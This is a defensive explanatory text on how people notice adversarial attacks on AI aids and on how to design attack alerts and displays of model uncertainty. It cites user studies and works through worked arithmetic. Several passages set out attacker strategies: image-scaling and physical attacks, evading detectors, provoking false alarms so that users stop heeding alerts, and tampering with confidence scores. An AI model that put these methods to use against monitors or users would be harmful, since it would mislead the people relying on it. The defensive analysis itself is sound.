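Even people looking for a fault in a model rarely suspect an attack. Image-scaling attacks exploit the way software shrinks pictures before a model processes them, so that a large picture of a dog becomes a cat when shrunk. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) asked 78 people, mostly computing students, why a model that sorts cats from dogs was doing badly. Every training picture they saw had been attacked, and the traces were exaggerated. Most blamed the pictures, but only 2 said someone had tampered with them, and 5 mentioned noise. Afterwards, 49% claimed to have considered an attack, so defenders should not rely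 heavily on users' accounts of their own vigilance. Once participants knew about the attack, they marked 57% of the attacked pictures in a quiz as attacked, but also 37% of the clean ones.

Drivers tend to find harmless explanations for attacks. Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 US car owners about an altered stop sign and a road with a dirty patch that misleads lane-keeping software. Participants could see that the altered sign and road were less clear than the clean ones, but on average still leaned towards thinking the AI would recognise them. The survey collected ratings and did not measure how often drivers detect attacks.

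Each participant then watched a video of a simulated car failing. Of the 57 who saw it overshoot the stop sign, 54 said it stopped there, and only 3 mentioned that the sign was malicious. Several of the 43 who saw the car swerve into a truck mistook the patch for ice. On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused the failure.

People do better with a second source of evidence that the attacker has not touched. In an experiment with spoofed drone positions, 36 people supervised simulated drones and received notices that a drone might be under attack, about half of which were false. By comparing the drone's camera view with its reported position on a map, participants identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false notices, with no formal training in spotting attacks. Because a notice prompted every check, these figures measure how well people can verify an alert, not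 how well they would detect attacks without one.

### Officers working with an automated attack detector

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested alerts on 32 air-force officers in eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated attack detector, the Sentinel, could alert the officer to a cyber-attack on the vehicle. In some missions it missed a real attack, and in others it gave a false alert. The researchers recorded the officers' suspicion and the quality and speed of their responses. The study provides direct evidence about alerts, but from a related kind of system.

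False alerts did little harm, and 95.3% of the responses to them were highly desirable. Missed attacks did much more harm. The officers grew suspicious and looked for more information even without an alert, but they took longer to respond and disagreed widely about what to do. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and counted 21.9% as overreliance, which here presumably means that officers trusted the Sentinel when it gave no alert.

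These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 out of 64 responses, the number that 32 officers would give in two missions of each kind. If the two groups of poor responses do not overlap, about two in five responses to a missed attack were poor, compared with one in twenty responses to a false alert.

Suspicion rose when an alert accompanied a real attack, but not when an alert came without one. Gay's dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert can prompt a wider search for information, which may lead to suspicion. Alerts should work this way, because a user who looks and finds nothing wrong can carry on as before.

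More suspicious officers performed worse overall, but a confusing mission could both arouse suspicion and lead to poor responses, so this does not show that suspicion is harmful. The link between suspicion and response speed is also unclear. The article reports slower responses to missed attacks, where suspicion was high, but the dissertation reports that response times were shorter when suspicion was greater.

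The good result for false alerts may not carry over to a hospital. Each officer probably saw only two false alerts, too few to learn to ignore the Sentinel. The officers could also look for more information about the vehicle, whereas a doctor with a flagged scan may have nothing else to check.

### Airline pilots with a vague warning

The results were less encouraging when the warning did not identify the problem. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, recruited 22 pilots for a simulator study and analysed the decisions of 21. The pilots had to turn at a set distance before a radio beacon. For 10 of them, a simulated attack made the beacon's needle swing round too early, as if the aircraft had already passed over the beacon.

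Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, air traffic control told the pilot that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems" and then barred further radio contact, so the pilot could not ask which systems might be affected.

| | Pilots who turned at the wrong point | Average workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
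| Attack, with warning | 3 of 10 | 42 |
| Attack, no warning | 6 of 10 | 49 |
| No attack, with warning | 3 of 11 | 37 |
| No attack, no warning | 0 of 11 | 24 |

With the warning, three fewer of the attacked pilots made the wrong turn, but three more of the pilots who weren't attacked did, so the total number of mistakes was the same. Neither change was statistically significant, and the groups were so small that only a very large effect could have been detected. After a false alarm, pilots also spent 39% of their measured viewing time on the basic flying instruments, down from 60%.

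Pilots' trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 3.95 on a seven-point scale after an attack without a warning, and 5.49 when there was no attack and no warning. Part of that gap could come from differences between the groups, since the attacked pilots were on average ten years older and had about six times as many flying hours. The warning had no significant effect on trust.

The warning cut wrong turns by 30 percentage points when the attack was real and increased them by 27 when it was not. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the warning would help overall only if at least 48% of warnings were true, but the numbers are too small for this to be a reliable target. The Sentinel experiment suggests a lower threshold, since false alerts there led to few poor responses, possibly because the officers could investigate an alert, while the pilots had an alarming message, a demanding manual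 approach and nobody to ask.

### How many alerts are true

As with flags from the knowledge-graph check, a smaller share of alerts are true when attacks are rare. If an attacker alters a share *p* of the inputs, and the detector flags a share *d* of altered inputs and *f* of clean ones, then

share of alerts that are true = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs. If 1 input in 100 is attacked, then 10,000 inputs include 100 attacked ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alerts are correct.

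| Inputs attacked | True alerts per 10,000 inputs | False alerts per 10,000 inputs | Share of alerts that are true | Chance that an unflagged input is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5 in 16 | 2,813 | 344 | 89% | 4.6% |

The last row uses the attack rate from the first phase of the bird experiment. A supplier who demonstrated the detector at that rate could truthfully report that almost nine in ten alerts were real, but a hospital that installed it might find that only one in fifty was real.

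An alert from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, the ratio of its 90% detection rate to its 5% false positive rate. If the odds were 99 to 1 against an attack before the alert, they are 5.5 to 1 against after it. To make half of the alerts true at that attack rate, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.9%.

Checking alerts improves the odds further. If doctors could verify them as accurately as the drone supervisors did, they would confirm 70 of the 90 true alerts and wrongly dismiss the other 20. They would also believe 79 of the 495 false alerts and dismiss the rest. About 47% of the alerts they believed would then be true, and they would make roughly eight checks for every attack caught.

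The defender can also count flags over a series of inputs, because an attack may come in a burst. If flags on clean inputs are independent, four or more will occur in 1.6% of clean groups of 20. If someone is attacking at the bird experiment's rate, four or more will occur in about 92% of groups. Over 10,000 clean inputs, an alarm that requires four flags in a group would go off falsely about 8 times, compared with 500 times for an alarm on every flag. However, flags may not be independent, since a newly installed scanner could make every image look unusual. The count would also miss an attacker who spaces out a few wrong answers, so it cannot replace individual checks on the most important inputs.

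### False alarms, misses and graded alerts

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking when there is no alert. Reliance in this sense is different from relying on the aid's recommendations. False alarms give users a reason to comply less, and missed attacks give them a reason to rely less on the absence of an alert. A defender who measures only compliance or only reliance will miss damage to the other.

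The loss of compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect. Gontar and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people who had experienced false alarms responded to true ones late or reluctantly, especially when they were busy. Some studies found that distrust also spreads to other functions of a system, but others contradict this. In their own experiment, each pilot experienced at most one false alarm or one missed attack, so the experiment could not show a cry-wolf effect. They note that a single miss lowered trust more than a single false alarm, but expect frequent false alarms to lower it considerably.

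The other danger is that users feel too safe when there is no alert, and the attacks the Sentinel missed showed how harmful this can be. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on a follow-up project with drone pilots, argues that users should stay appropriately suspicious even when the system has issued no alert.

How suspicious a user should be of an unflagged input depends on the attacker. If 1 input in 100 is attacked and the detector catches 90% of attacks, an unflagged input has a 0.1% chance of being altered, and a doctor who treated every unflagged scan with suspicion would waste a lot of time. But an attacker who can evade the detector every time, as Carlini and Wagner did with several detectors, raises that chance to about 1%, the same as if there were no detector. An aid should therefore not display "no tampering found" beside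 each answer, because that reassurance would be least reliable against the most capable attackers.

Gontar and colleagues recommend graded alerts, also called likelihood alarms, which tell the user how certain the threat is. They did not test them. The case for grading is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the detector above also has a stricter setting, which catches 60% of attacks and flags only 0.2% of clean inputs. With 1 input in 100 attacked, 10,000 inputs would produce:

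| Alert | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (passes the stricter setting) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Weak (passes only the looser setting) | 30 | 475 | 6% |

A single kind of alert would combine these and be right 15% of the time. Separating them gives users 80 alerts that usually deserve attention and leaves 505 that the defender can handle in some less burdensome way. The benefit depends on the detector's scores being informative under attack, and an attacker who knows the stricter threshold might make alterations that score just below it.

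### Whom to alert, and when to withhold the answer

When an alert comes, the software can withhold the aid's recommendation, so that the user decides alone. This helps only if the alert is likely enough to be true. Suppose the aid gets a share *a* of clean inputs right and no attacked ones, and the user alone gets a share *u* right. If a share *t* of alerts is true, withholding the answer produces more right decisions when

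*t* > 1 − *u* / *a*.

With the earlier accuracies of 95% for the aid and 70% for the user, the threshold is 26%. The software should withhold the answer after a strong alert, because users would get about 24 of every 100 decisions right by following the aid and 70 by working alone. It should show the answer after a weak alert, because users who followed the aid would get 89 right. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time alone, the threshold falls to about 5%, and withholding becomes worthwhile even after weak alerts.

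The formula assumes that the aid is as accurate on clean inputs that trigger the detector as on other clean inputs. The aid may be less accurate on the flagged ones, because detectors also flag rare diseases and images from unfamiliar machines. If so, the defender should withhold the aid's advice somewhat more readily than the formula suggests.

It also assumes that the attack leaves the user's own judgement intact, which is reasonable for slight pixel changes but not for an inserted tumour. A doctor working without the aid from an altered mammogram may still reach the answer the attacker wanted. For images, it is therefore better to respond to a strong alert by withholding the scan as well, fetching the original from the scanner or repeating the scan, and running the aid again on the clean version.

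Whether an alert justifies a second look depends on the stakes as well as the alert's accuracy. If a second look catches 78% of attacks and the benefit of catching one is a hundred times the burden of looking, a second look is worthwhile even when only 1 alert in 50 is true. A hospital could therefore have a colleague reread scans for faint lung nodules after even a weak alert, but ignore weak alerts on scans for fractures.

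Alerts can go to people other than the aid's users, such as security staff. A doctor can judge whether an answer fits a patient, but no single doctor would notice that twenty flags came from the same machine. Security staff can see this and act on the cause. The figures above suggest sending every flag to security staff but only the strong ones to doctors. If the staff find that someone has compromised a scanner, they should tell every doctor who reads its images, including those who have seen no alert.

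This division of labour is untested. In the example, 30 of the 90 attacks that the detector catches would set off only weak alerts, and the doctor might act on the answer before anyone investigated. For urgent or irreversible decisions, the software could hold the answer until a second person had reviewed it.

### What the message should say

The warning the pilots received is an example of what to avoid, because it suggested that any system could be under attack and gave them no way to narrow it down. When asked what they would have liked to hear from air traffic control, the pilots said they wanted to know more about the attack, including which components it affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend that an alert name the affected system, state the degree of certainty, and offer options with a brief reason for each.

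The drivers' answers depended on whether they had understood the danger. Of the 43 people who watched the car hit a truck, 34 wanted an alert, 20 wanted the reasons for the AI's decision, and 11 wanted an explicit request to take over. Of the 57 who watched the car overshoot the stop sign, only 19 wanted an alert, and 25 gave answers suggesting they did not see why a driver would need to take over. Asking users what they want is therefore a poor way to design an alert for an attack they would not recognise.

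Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, planned a more detailed alert for drone pilots. Their Sentinel would name the damaged subsystem and might also give the number of past attacks of the same kind. For some responses, it would predict how much of the system would work afterwards and how long recovery would take, with a margin of error for each. The pilot could also ignore the alert. This much detail suits someone with several ways to recover a drone, but a doctor in a busy clinic needs less.

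For a strongly flagged scan, the alert could say something like: "This image may have been altered after it left the scanner. The aid's answer is hidden. Open the original before deciding. Security staff have the details." This has two advantages over a general reminder that AI advice can be wrong. It identifies the suspect input, so the doctor has no reason to distrust the aid's answers on other scans. It also gives the doctor a way to settle whether the image was altered, which the evidence from the drones and the Sentinel suggests is the most useful part.

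It is harder to say how likely the attack is. "Three in four alerts like this are real" is easy to understand, but it holds only while attackers alter about 1 input in 100. If the rate fell to 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in four strong alerts would be real. The defender can keep the figure roughly up to date by recording what each investigation found, and should leave it out of alerts until there are enough results to support it.

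### Attackers who provoke false alarms

An attacker has to fool the model, evade the detector and avoid arousing the user's suspicion to make the user accept a wrong answer. But an image with conspicuous noise may be enough to provoke an alert, even if the aid's answer about that image is correct.

Suppose the software withholds the aid's answer after every strong alert. If the aid is right 95% of the time and the user alone is right 70% of the time, an attacker who provokes 100 alerts causes 25 more wrong decisions. To do the same damage with wrong answers, the attacker would have to slip about 26 of them past both the detector and the user. Provoking alerts is therefore the better attack if each alert takes less than a quarter of the effort of getting a wrong answer through.

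An attacker can also provoke alerts so that users will later accept wrong answers. In the example of graded alerts, 60 of 80 strong alerts were about attacks on the aid's answers. If the attacker provokes 400 more that leave the answer correct, the share falls to one in eight. These added alerts are accurate in that someone did tamper with the images, but doctors who keep finding that the aid was right will learn that an alert seldom means a wrong answer, and will probably begin to dismiss the alerts. The attacker can then send images that make the aid answer wrongly.

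The defender can make provoking alerts less useful to an attacker. If the software responds to an alert by fetching a signed original and running the aid on that, a provoked alert briefly delays the aid's answer instead of blocking it. When many flags come from one upload account, the software can block the account and send security staff a single message, although a determined attacker will open more accounts. The upload page should hide both alerts and the aid's answers from the sender.

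None of the experiments above included an attacker who provoked alerts, so they don't show how many alerts it would take before users stopped responding. Defenders can at least measure how easily the detector can be fooled. The team that tries to get altered inputs past the detector should also try to set it off with harmless ones and report how many attempts each task took.

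## Showing users how uncertain the model is

An aid's ordinary mistakes may not trigger an attack alert, so users need another way to tell which recommendations to doubt. The aid can show how likely each recommendation is to be right. It can give a number ("82% confident"), express its uncertainty in words ("I'm not sure, but it may be pneumonia"), or list several possible answers instead of one.

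The experiments below provide no direct evidence about defending against attacks, because nobody attacked the aid or its uncertainty estimates. The aid's mistakes were either ordinary or scripted by the researchers.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw number for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if the raw numbers for pneumonia, fluid on the lungs and a tumour are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. The aid recommends pneumonia and shows 84% as its confidence.

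This calculation does not ensure that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated scores by themselves.

Language models also produce probabilities, but for the next piece of text rather than for a diagnosis. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the models' confidence in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". The probability of the answer's exact wording would be a poor measure of confidence, because a correct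 sentence can have a low probability just because it could be phrased in many other ways.

### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, an engineer groups past cases by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |average confidence − share right|

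Here is an invented example with 200 diagnoses:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–100% | 140 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

The calibration error is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 12, or 10.4 points. This model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the other two, but the calibration error does not reflect that difference because the formula ignores the direction of each gap.

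A low calibration error does not make a score useful. If an aid is right 75% of the time and shows 75% confidence in every case, its calibration error is zero, but the user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The three language models they tested had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78.

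### Correcting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects the model's probabilities by dividing all the raw numbers by the same value *T*, called the temperature, before the softmax step. If *T* is 2, the raw numbers 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The engineer picks the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the right answers in a set of cases not used in training.

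Pneumonia is still the most likely answer after temperature scaling, so the model's accuracy stays the same. When there are only two possible answers, scaling also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

A single temperature also shifts confidence in the same direction for every case. In the table above, average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 75%, so a temperature above 1 would probably help overall. But it would further lower confidence in the 20 cases where it was already too low. An aid that is overconfident on skin photographs and underconfident on chest X-rays needs a separate temperature for each.

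### Building a prediction set

A prediction set gives the user a list of possible answers, which is longer when the model is less certain. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer. It works with any classifier and needs only a set of calibration cases with known answers:

1. For each calibration case, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
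2. It sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new case, it calculates the same score for every possible answer, and lists each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.85. An answer then makes the list if the model gives it a probability of at least 15%. Two new chest scans might look like this:

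| Possible answer | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 92% | 48% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 5% | 30% |
| Tumour | 2% | 17% |
| Tuberculosis | 1% | 5% |
| **List shown to the doctor** | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, fluid, tumour |

The method relies on the new case being similar to the calibration cases. If all 20 cases come from the same source, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the list includes the right answer 90% of the time.

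### What the guarantee promises for one patient

The 90% guarantee is an average over many cases. It does not show whether a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis, and the rate can be lower for some kinds of case. Suppose that 80 of 100 scans produce a single answer, which is right for 76 of them, and the other 20 produce longer lists, which contain the right answer for 14. Overall, 90% of the lists contain the right answer, but only 70% of the longer ones do. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with long lists.

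The guaranteed rate is also an average over the calibration samples that could have been drawn. With only 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance of getting a threshold for which fewer than 80% of future lists contain the right answer. With 2,000 cases, the true rate will usually be within about a percentage point of the target. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, as they do when an attacker alters them.

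Even when the guarantee holds, it may not match what a doctor needs. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals is unclear. The list for the second scan, for example, leaves out tuberculosis, which has a probability of 5%. But if missing tuberculosis does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the doctor should test for it at any probability above about 1%. The list also doesn't show that pneumonia, at 48%, is much more likely than a tumour, at 17%. If the doctor could trust the probabilities, they would be more useful than the list.

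### Experiments with numbers

In an early experiment on numerical confidence, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI aid. Participants relied on the aid more when its confidence was high, as a designer would hope, but their decisions became no more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that accuracy did not improve because the cases in which the aid had low confidence were also hard for people.

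The same display can therefore help or harm, depending on whether users are more accurate than the aid on the cases where its confidence is low. Take the aid from the earlier example, which is right on 95 of 100 decisions. Suppose it shows high confidence on 80 of them, with 79 right, and low confidence on the other 20, with 16 right. A user who decides those 20 cases alone, and also finds them hard, might get 12 right. That would lower the total from 95 to 91, so this user would do better to follow the aid even when its confidence is low. A user who is good at those cases might get 18 right and raise the total to 97.

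Other experiments on showing numerical confidence have had mixed results. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which showing confidence scores made people better at classifying sentiment and answering questions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites two in which better calibration did not help. In one, people tended to do better with scores skewed towards overconfidence or underconfidence. In the other, showing scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

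One explanation, which Nalisnick and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that users know things the model does not. Suppose an aid gives a doctor 100 recommendations, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The doctor already feels sure about 60 of the patients, and the aid is right on 57 of those. It is right on only 23 of the other 40, or about 58%. The doctor most needs the score for these 40 patients, but 80% is far too high for them. A remedy based on this theory is to calibrate scores separately for cases where users feel sure and cases where they don't. A hospital could do this if its doctors recorded how sure they felt about a sample of past cases.

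### Experiments with words

Kim and colleagues tested verbal hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and could also consult other sources. In one of these groups, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In another, half of the answers included an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

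First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement in accuracy appeared to come from less overreliance on the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

This success is less clear than it looks because the researchers assigned the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, so the hedges gave participants no information about which answers to distrust. They probably helped by making people more sceptical in general, which is useful when an aid is right only half the time, as this one was. Suppose people who look a question up themselves get it right 70% of the time. If hedges lead them to do this for 100 answers they would otherwise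 have accepted, they get 20 more right with this aid, but 25 fewer with an aid that is right 95% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another study in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

Small differences in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

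| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few designers would expect reliance to differ by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". The percentages listed are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But people almost never relied on answers after "I'm not sure", so using that phrase to express mild doubt would lead them to disregard answers that are probably right.

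Hedges are more informative when they match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues studied this by asking 301 people to estimate how likely language models' answers were to be right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6. The models' own confidence scores, which participants did not see, separated them much better. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

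In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure each explanation sounded. They kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low score. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used an aid whose hedges matched its confidence throughout. Someone who did might learn to trust the hedges and benefit more.

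On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Matched hedges did not make their choices more accurate, because a user who doubts an answer still needs some way of finding a better one, and most participants lacked specialist knowledge. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

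The 2026 experiment *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answer. Showing it for individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without improving their ability to detect errors. Showing it once for the whole answer, or separately for each relation the answer described, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Showing it for each relation also led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. This drop in checking is the most worrying effect for a defender, because users who check other sources less see less of the evidence that an attacker may not have tampered with.

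### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 people, each doing one of three tasks. Each task had three groups of 50. One group had no help, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was. The effects in the table are differences in participants' accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

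| Task | Model's top answer right | Average length of conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Naming the emotion in a comment | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The experiment provides stronger evidence of better decisions than the studies of numbers or hedges do. But it had no group that saw a single recommendation with a confidence score, so it does not show that sets are better than numbers.

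On two of the tasks, participants would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. On the emotion task, participants shown conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, those shown lists of three were right 55.4% of the time, and the model alone was right 67.2% of the time. The display did not show which answer in a longer list the model ranked highest. If an aid is more accurate than its users, replacing its recommendation with a set could therefore lower accuracy.

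The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Even without help, people did worse on the cases with longer sets, so, as in the income experiment, the same cases were hard for both the model and its users. The improvement seems to have come mainly from participants following confident, correct answers rather than catching wrong ones. A further test on the emotion task supports this, because accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the researchers changed the method to produce fewer single-answer sets with the same stated guarantee.

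Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to how often they had been told the sets contained the right answer (94%, 92% and 98%). Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length better show people when to trust them. But matching the average does not prove this, because a person who chose an answer outside the set on a random 8% of cases would also match a 92% guarantee. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn how reliable the sets were in a way most doctors can't.

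The researchers speculate that having a person make the decision may be the most robust defence against adversarial examples, because these do not fool people. Their results give some reason to doubt this. For a few kinds of object on which the model did badly, such as batteries and buckets, people who were given the model's sets tended to do worse than people without help. The poor sets misled some people even though they had a clear idea of what a bucket looks like.

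### When the confidence scores are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI aid's average confidence is ten percentage points above or below its accuracy. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with the aid's answer and confidence score. Alone, they were right about 65% of the time. The aid was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

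Each of the study's two experiments had 126 people in three groups of 42. Participants did 10 practice tasks, answered questions about the aid, and then did 30 more tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, they had no feedback during practice either. When the researchers asked whether the aid was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident aid and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly, fewer than the 14 expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the confidence scores were about right.

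In the second experiment, participants read beforehand whether their aid was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback after each practice task and learned the aid's accuracy at the end. This time, 32 of 42 recognised the underconfident aid and 31 of 42 the overconfident one. About a quarter still misjudged their aid, although they had ticked a box to say they understood.

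| Average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, participants' accuracy improved about two-fifths less between their first and final answers when the model's confidence was ten points too high or too low. Underconfidence made them reject more right answers, and overconfidence made them accept more wrong ones.

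Telling people that their aid was miscalibrated did not solve either problem. Those with the overconfident aid accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so their accuracy did not improve significantly. They adopted its advice less often than people with the calibrated aid, although the two aids were equally accurate. People who were told that their aid was underconfident, and therefore more accurate than its confidence scores implied, trusted its predictions less than people with the same aid who were not told. Li and colleagues suggest that people may see an aid's low confidence as a lack of skill, as they might with a coworker.

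The message may have contributed to the overcorrection. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the actual one. The second experiment also combined the message with feedback, so it's unclear which of them lowered trust. Because the told and untold groups came from separate experiments, comparisons between them are less reliable than those within each experiment.

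If a defender knows that an aid's scores are ten points too high, it is better to correct the scores than to ask users to adjust for the error themselves. Li and colleagues also see calibrated scores as the real solution, but argue that users should know about any miscalibration that remains. If so, giving users a corrected figure, such as "answers marked 80% have been right about 70% of the time", seems safer than telling them the aid is overconfident. Nobody in the study saw such a message, and no group worked without confidence scores, so the results do not show whether a score that is off by ten points is worse than no score at all.

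### When a display improves decisions

Displays of uncertainty usually change how often people follow an aid, but this improves their decisions only if the change falls on the right cases. A designer can check this by measuring how often users follow right and wrong recommendations, with and without the display. If the aid is right a share *a* of the time, and the display makes users follow wrong recommendations less often by *W* points and right ones less often by *R* points, then decisions improve only when

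(1 − *a*) × *W* > *a* × *R*.

This is generous to the display, because it assumes that users who reject a wrong answer always find the right one.

| Aid's accuracy | How many times larger the fall on wrong answers must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 19 |

Kim and colleagues used an aid in the first row, where doubting right and wrong answers alike does not increase errors. In the last row, a display that makes users reject 30% more of the wrong answers does harm if it also makes them reject 2% more of the right ones. Results from experiments with poor aids are therefore weak evidence about good ones, and most hospitals would presumably buy only a good one. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a hospital could still tolerate more rejections of right answers when accepting a wrong one would be very dangerous.

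When an aid is accurate, an uncertainty display may help more by getting users to follow confident recommendations than by helping them catch wrong ones. If an aid is right 95% of the time and a display raises the share of its right answers that doctors follow from 90% to 96%, they make 5.7 more correct decisions in every 100. Catching every wrong answer would add at most 5. The conformal sets seem to have helped in this way. However, users could also become more likely to follow a wrong answer if an attacker gave it a high confidence score, so this effect is a benefit only as long as the scores stay reliable.

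For the hospital's imaging aid, a calibrated score beside the recommendation is the most sensible starting point. The doctor still sees the recommendation and can weigh the stakes, although the evidence that the score improves decisions is mixed. The hospital should calibrate it on its own patients, separately for each type of image. A prediction set, preferably with probabilities, is worth trying where a doctor can order a test to choose between the listed diagnoses. Verbal hedges suit aids that already answer in sentences, but the software should use the calibrated score to choose from a few phrases whose effects the hospital has measured.

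Whichever display the hospital chooses, it also needs to give doctors something to do when the aid's confidence is low, such as asking a colleague or looking at earlier scans. In most of these experiments, people could tell that the aid's confidence was low but had no better answer of their own.

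## Keeping uncertainty estimates sound under attack

Doctors can use a confidence score to decide which recommendations to doubt, so an attacker has reason to tamper with the score as well as the answer. The attacks and defences below were tested without users. The closest evidence on how people respond to bad scores is the experiment by Li and colleagues, which studied miscalibrated scores but not attacks.

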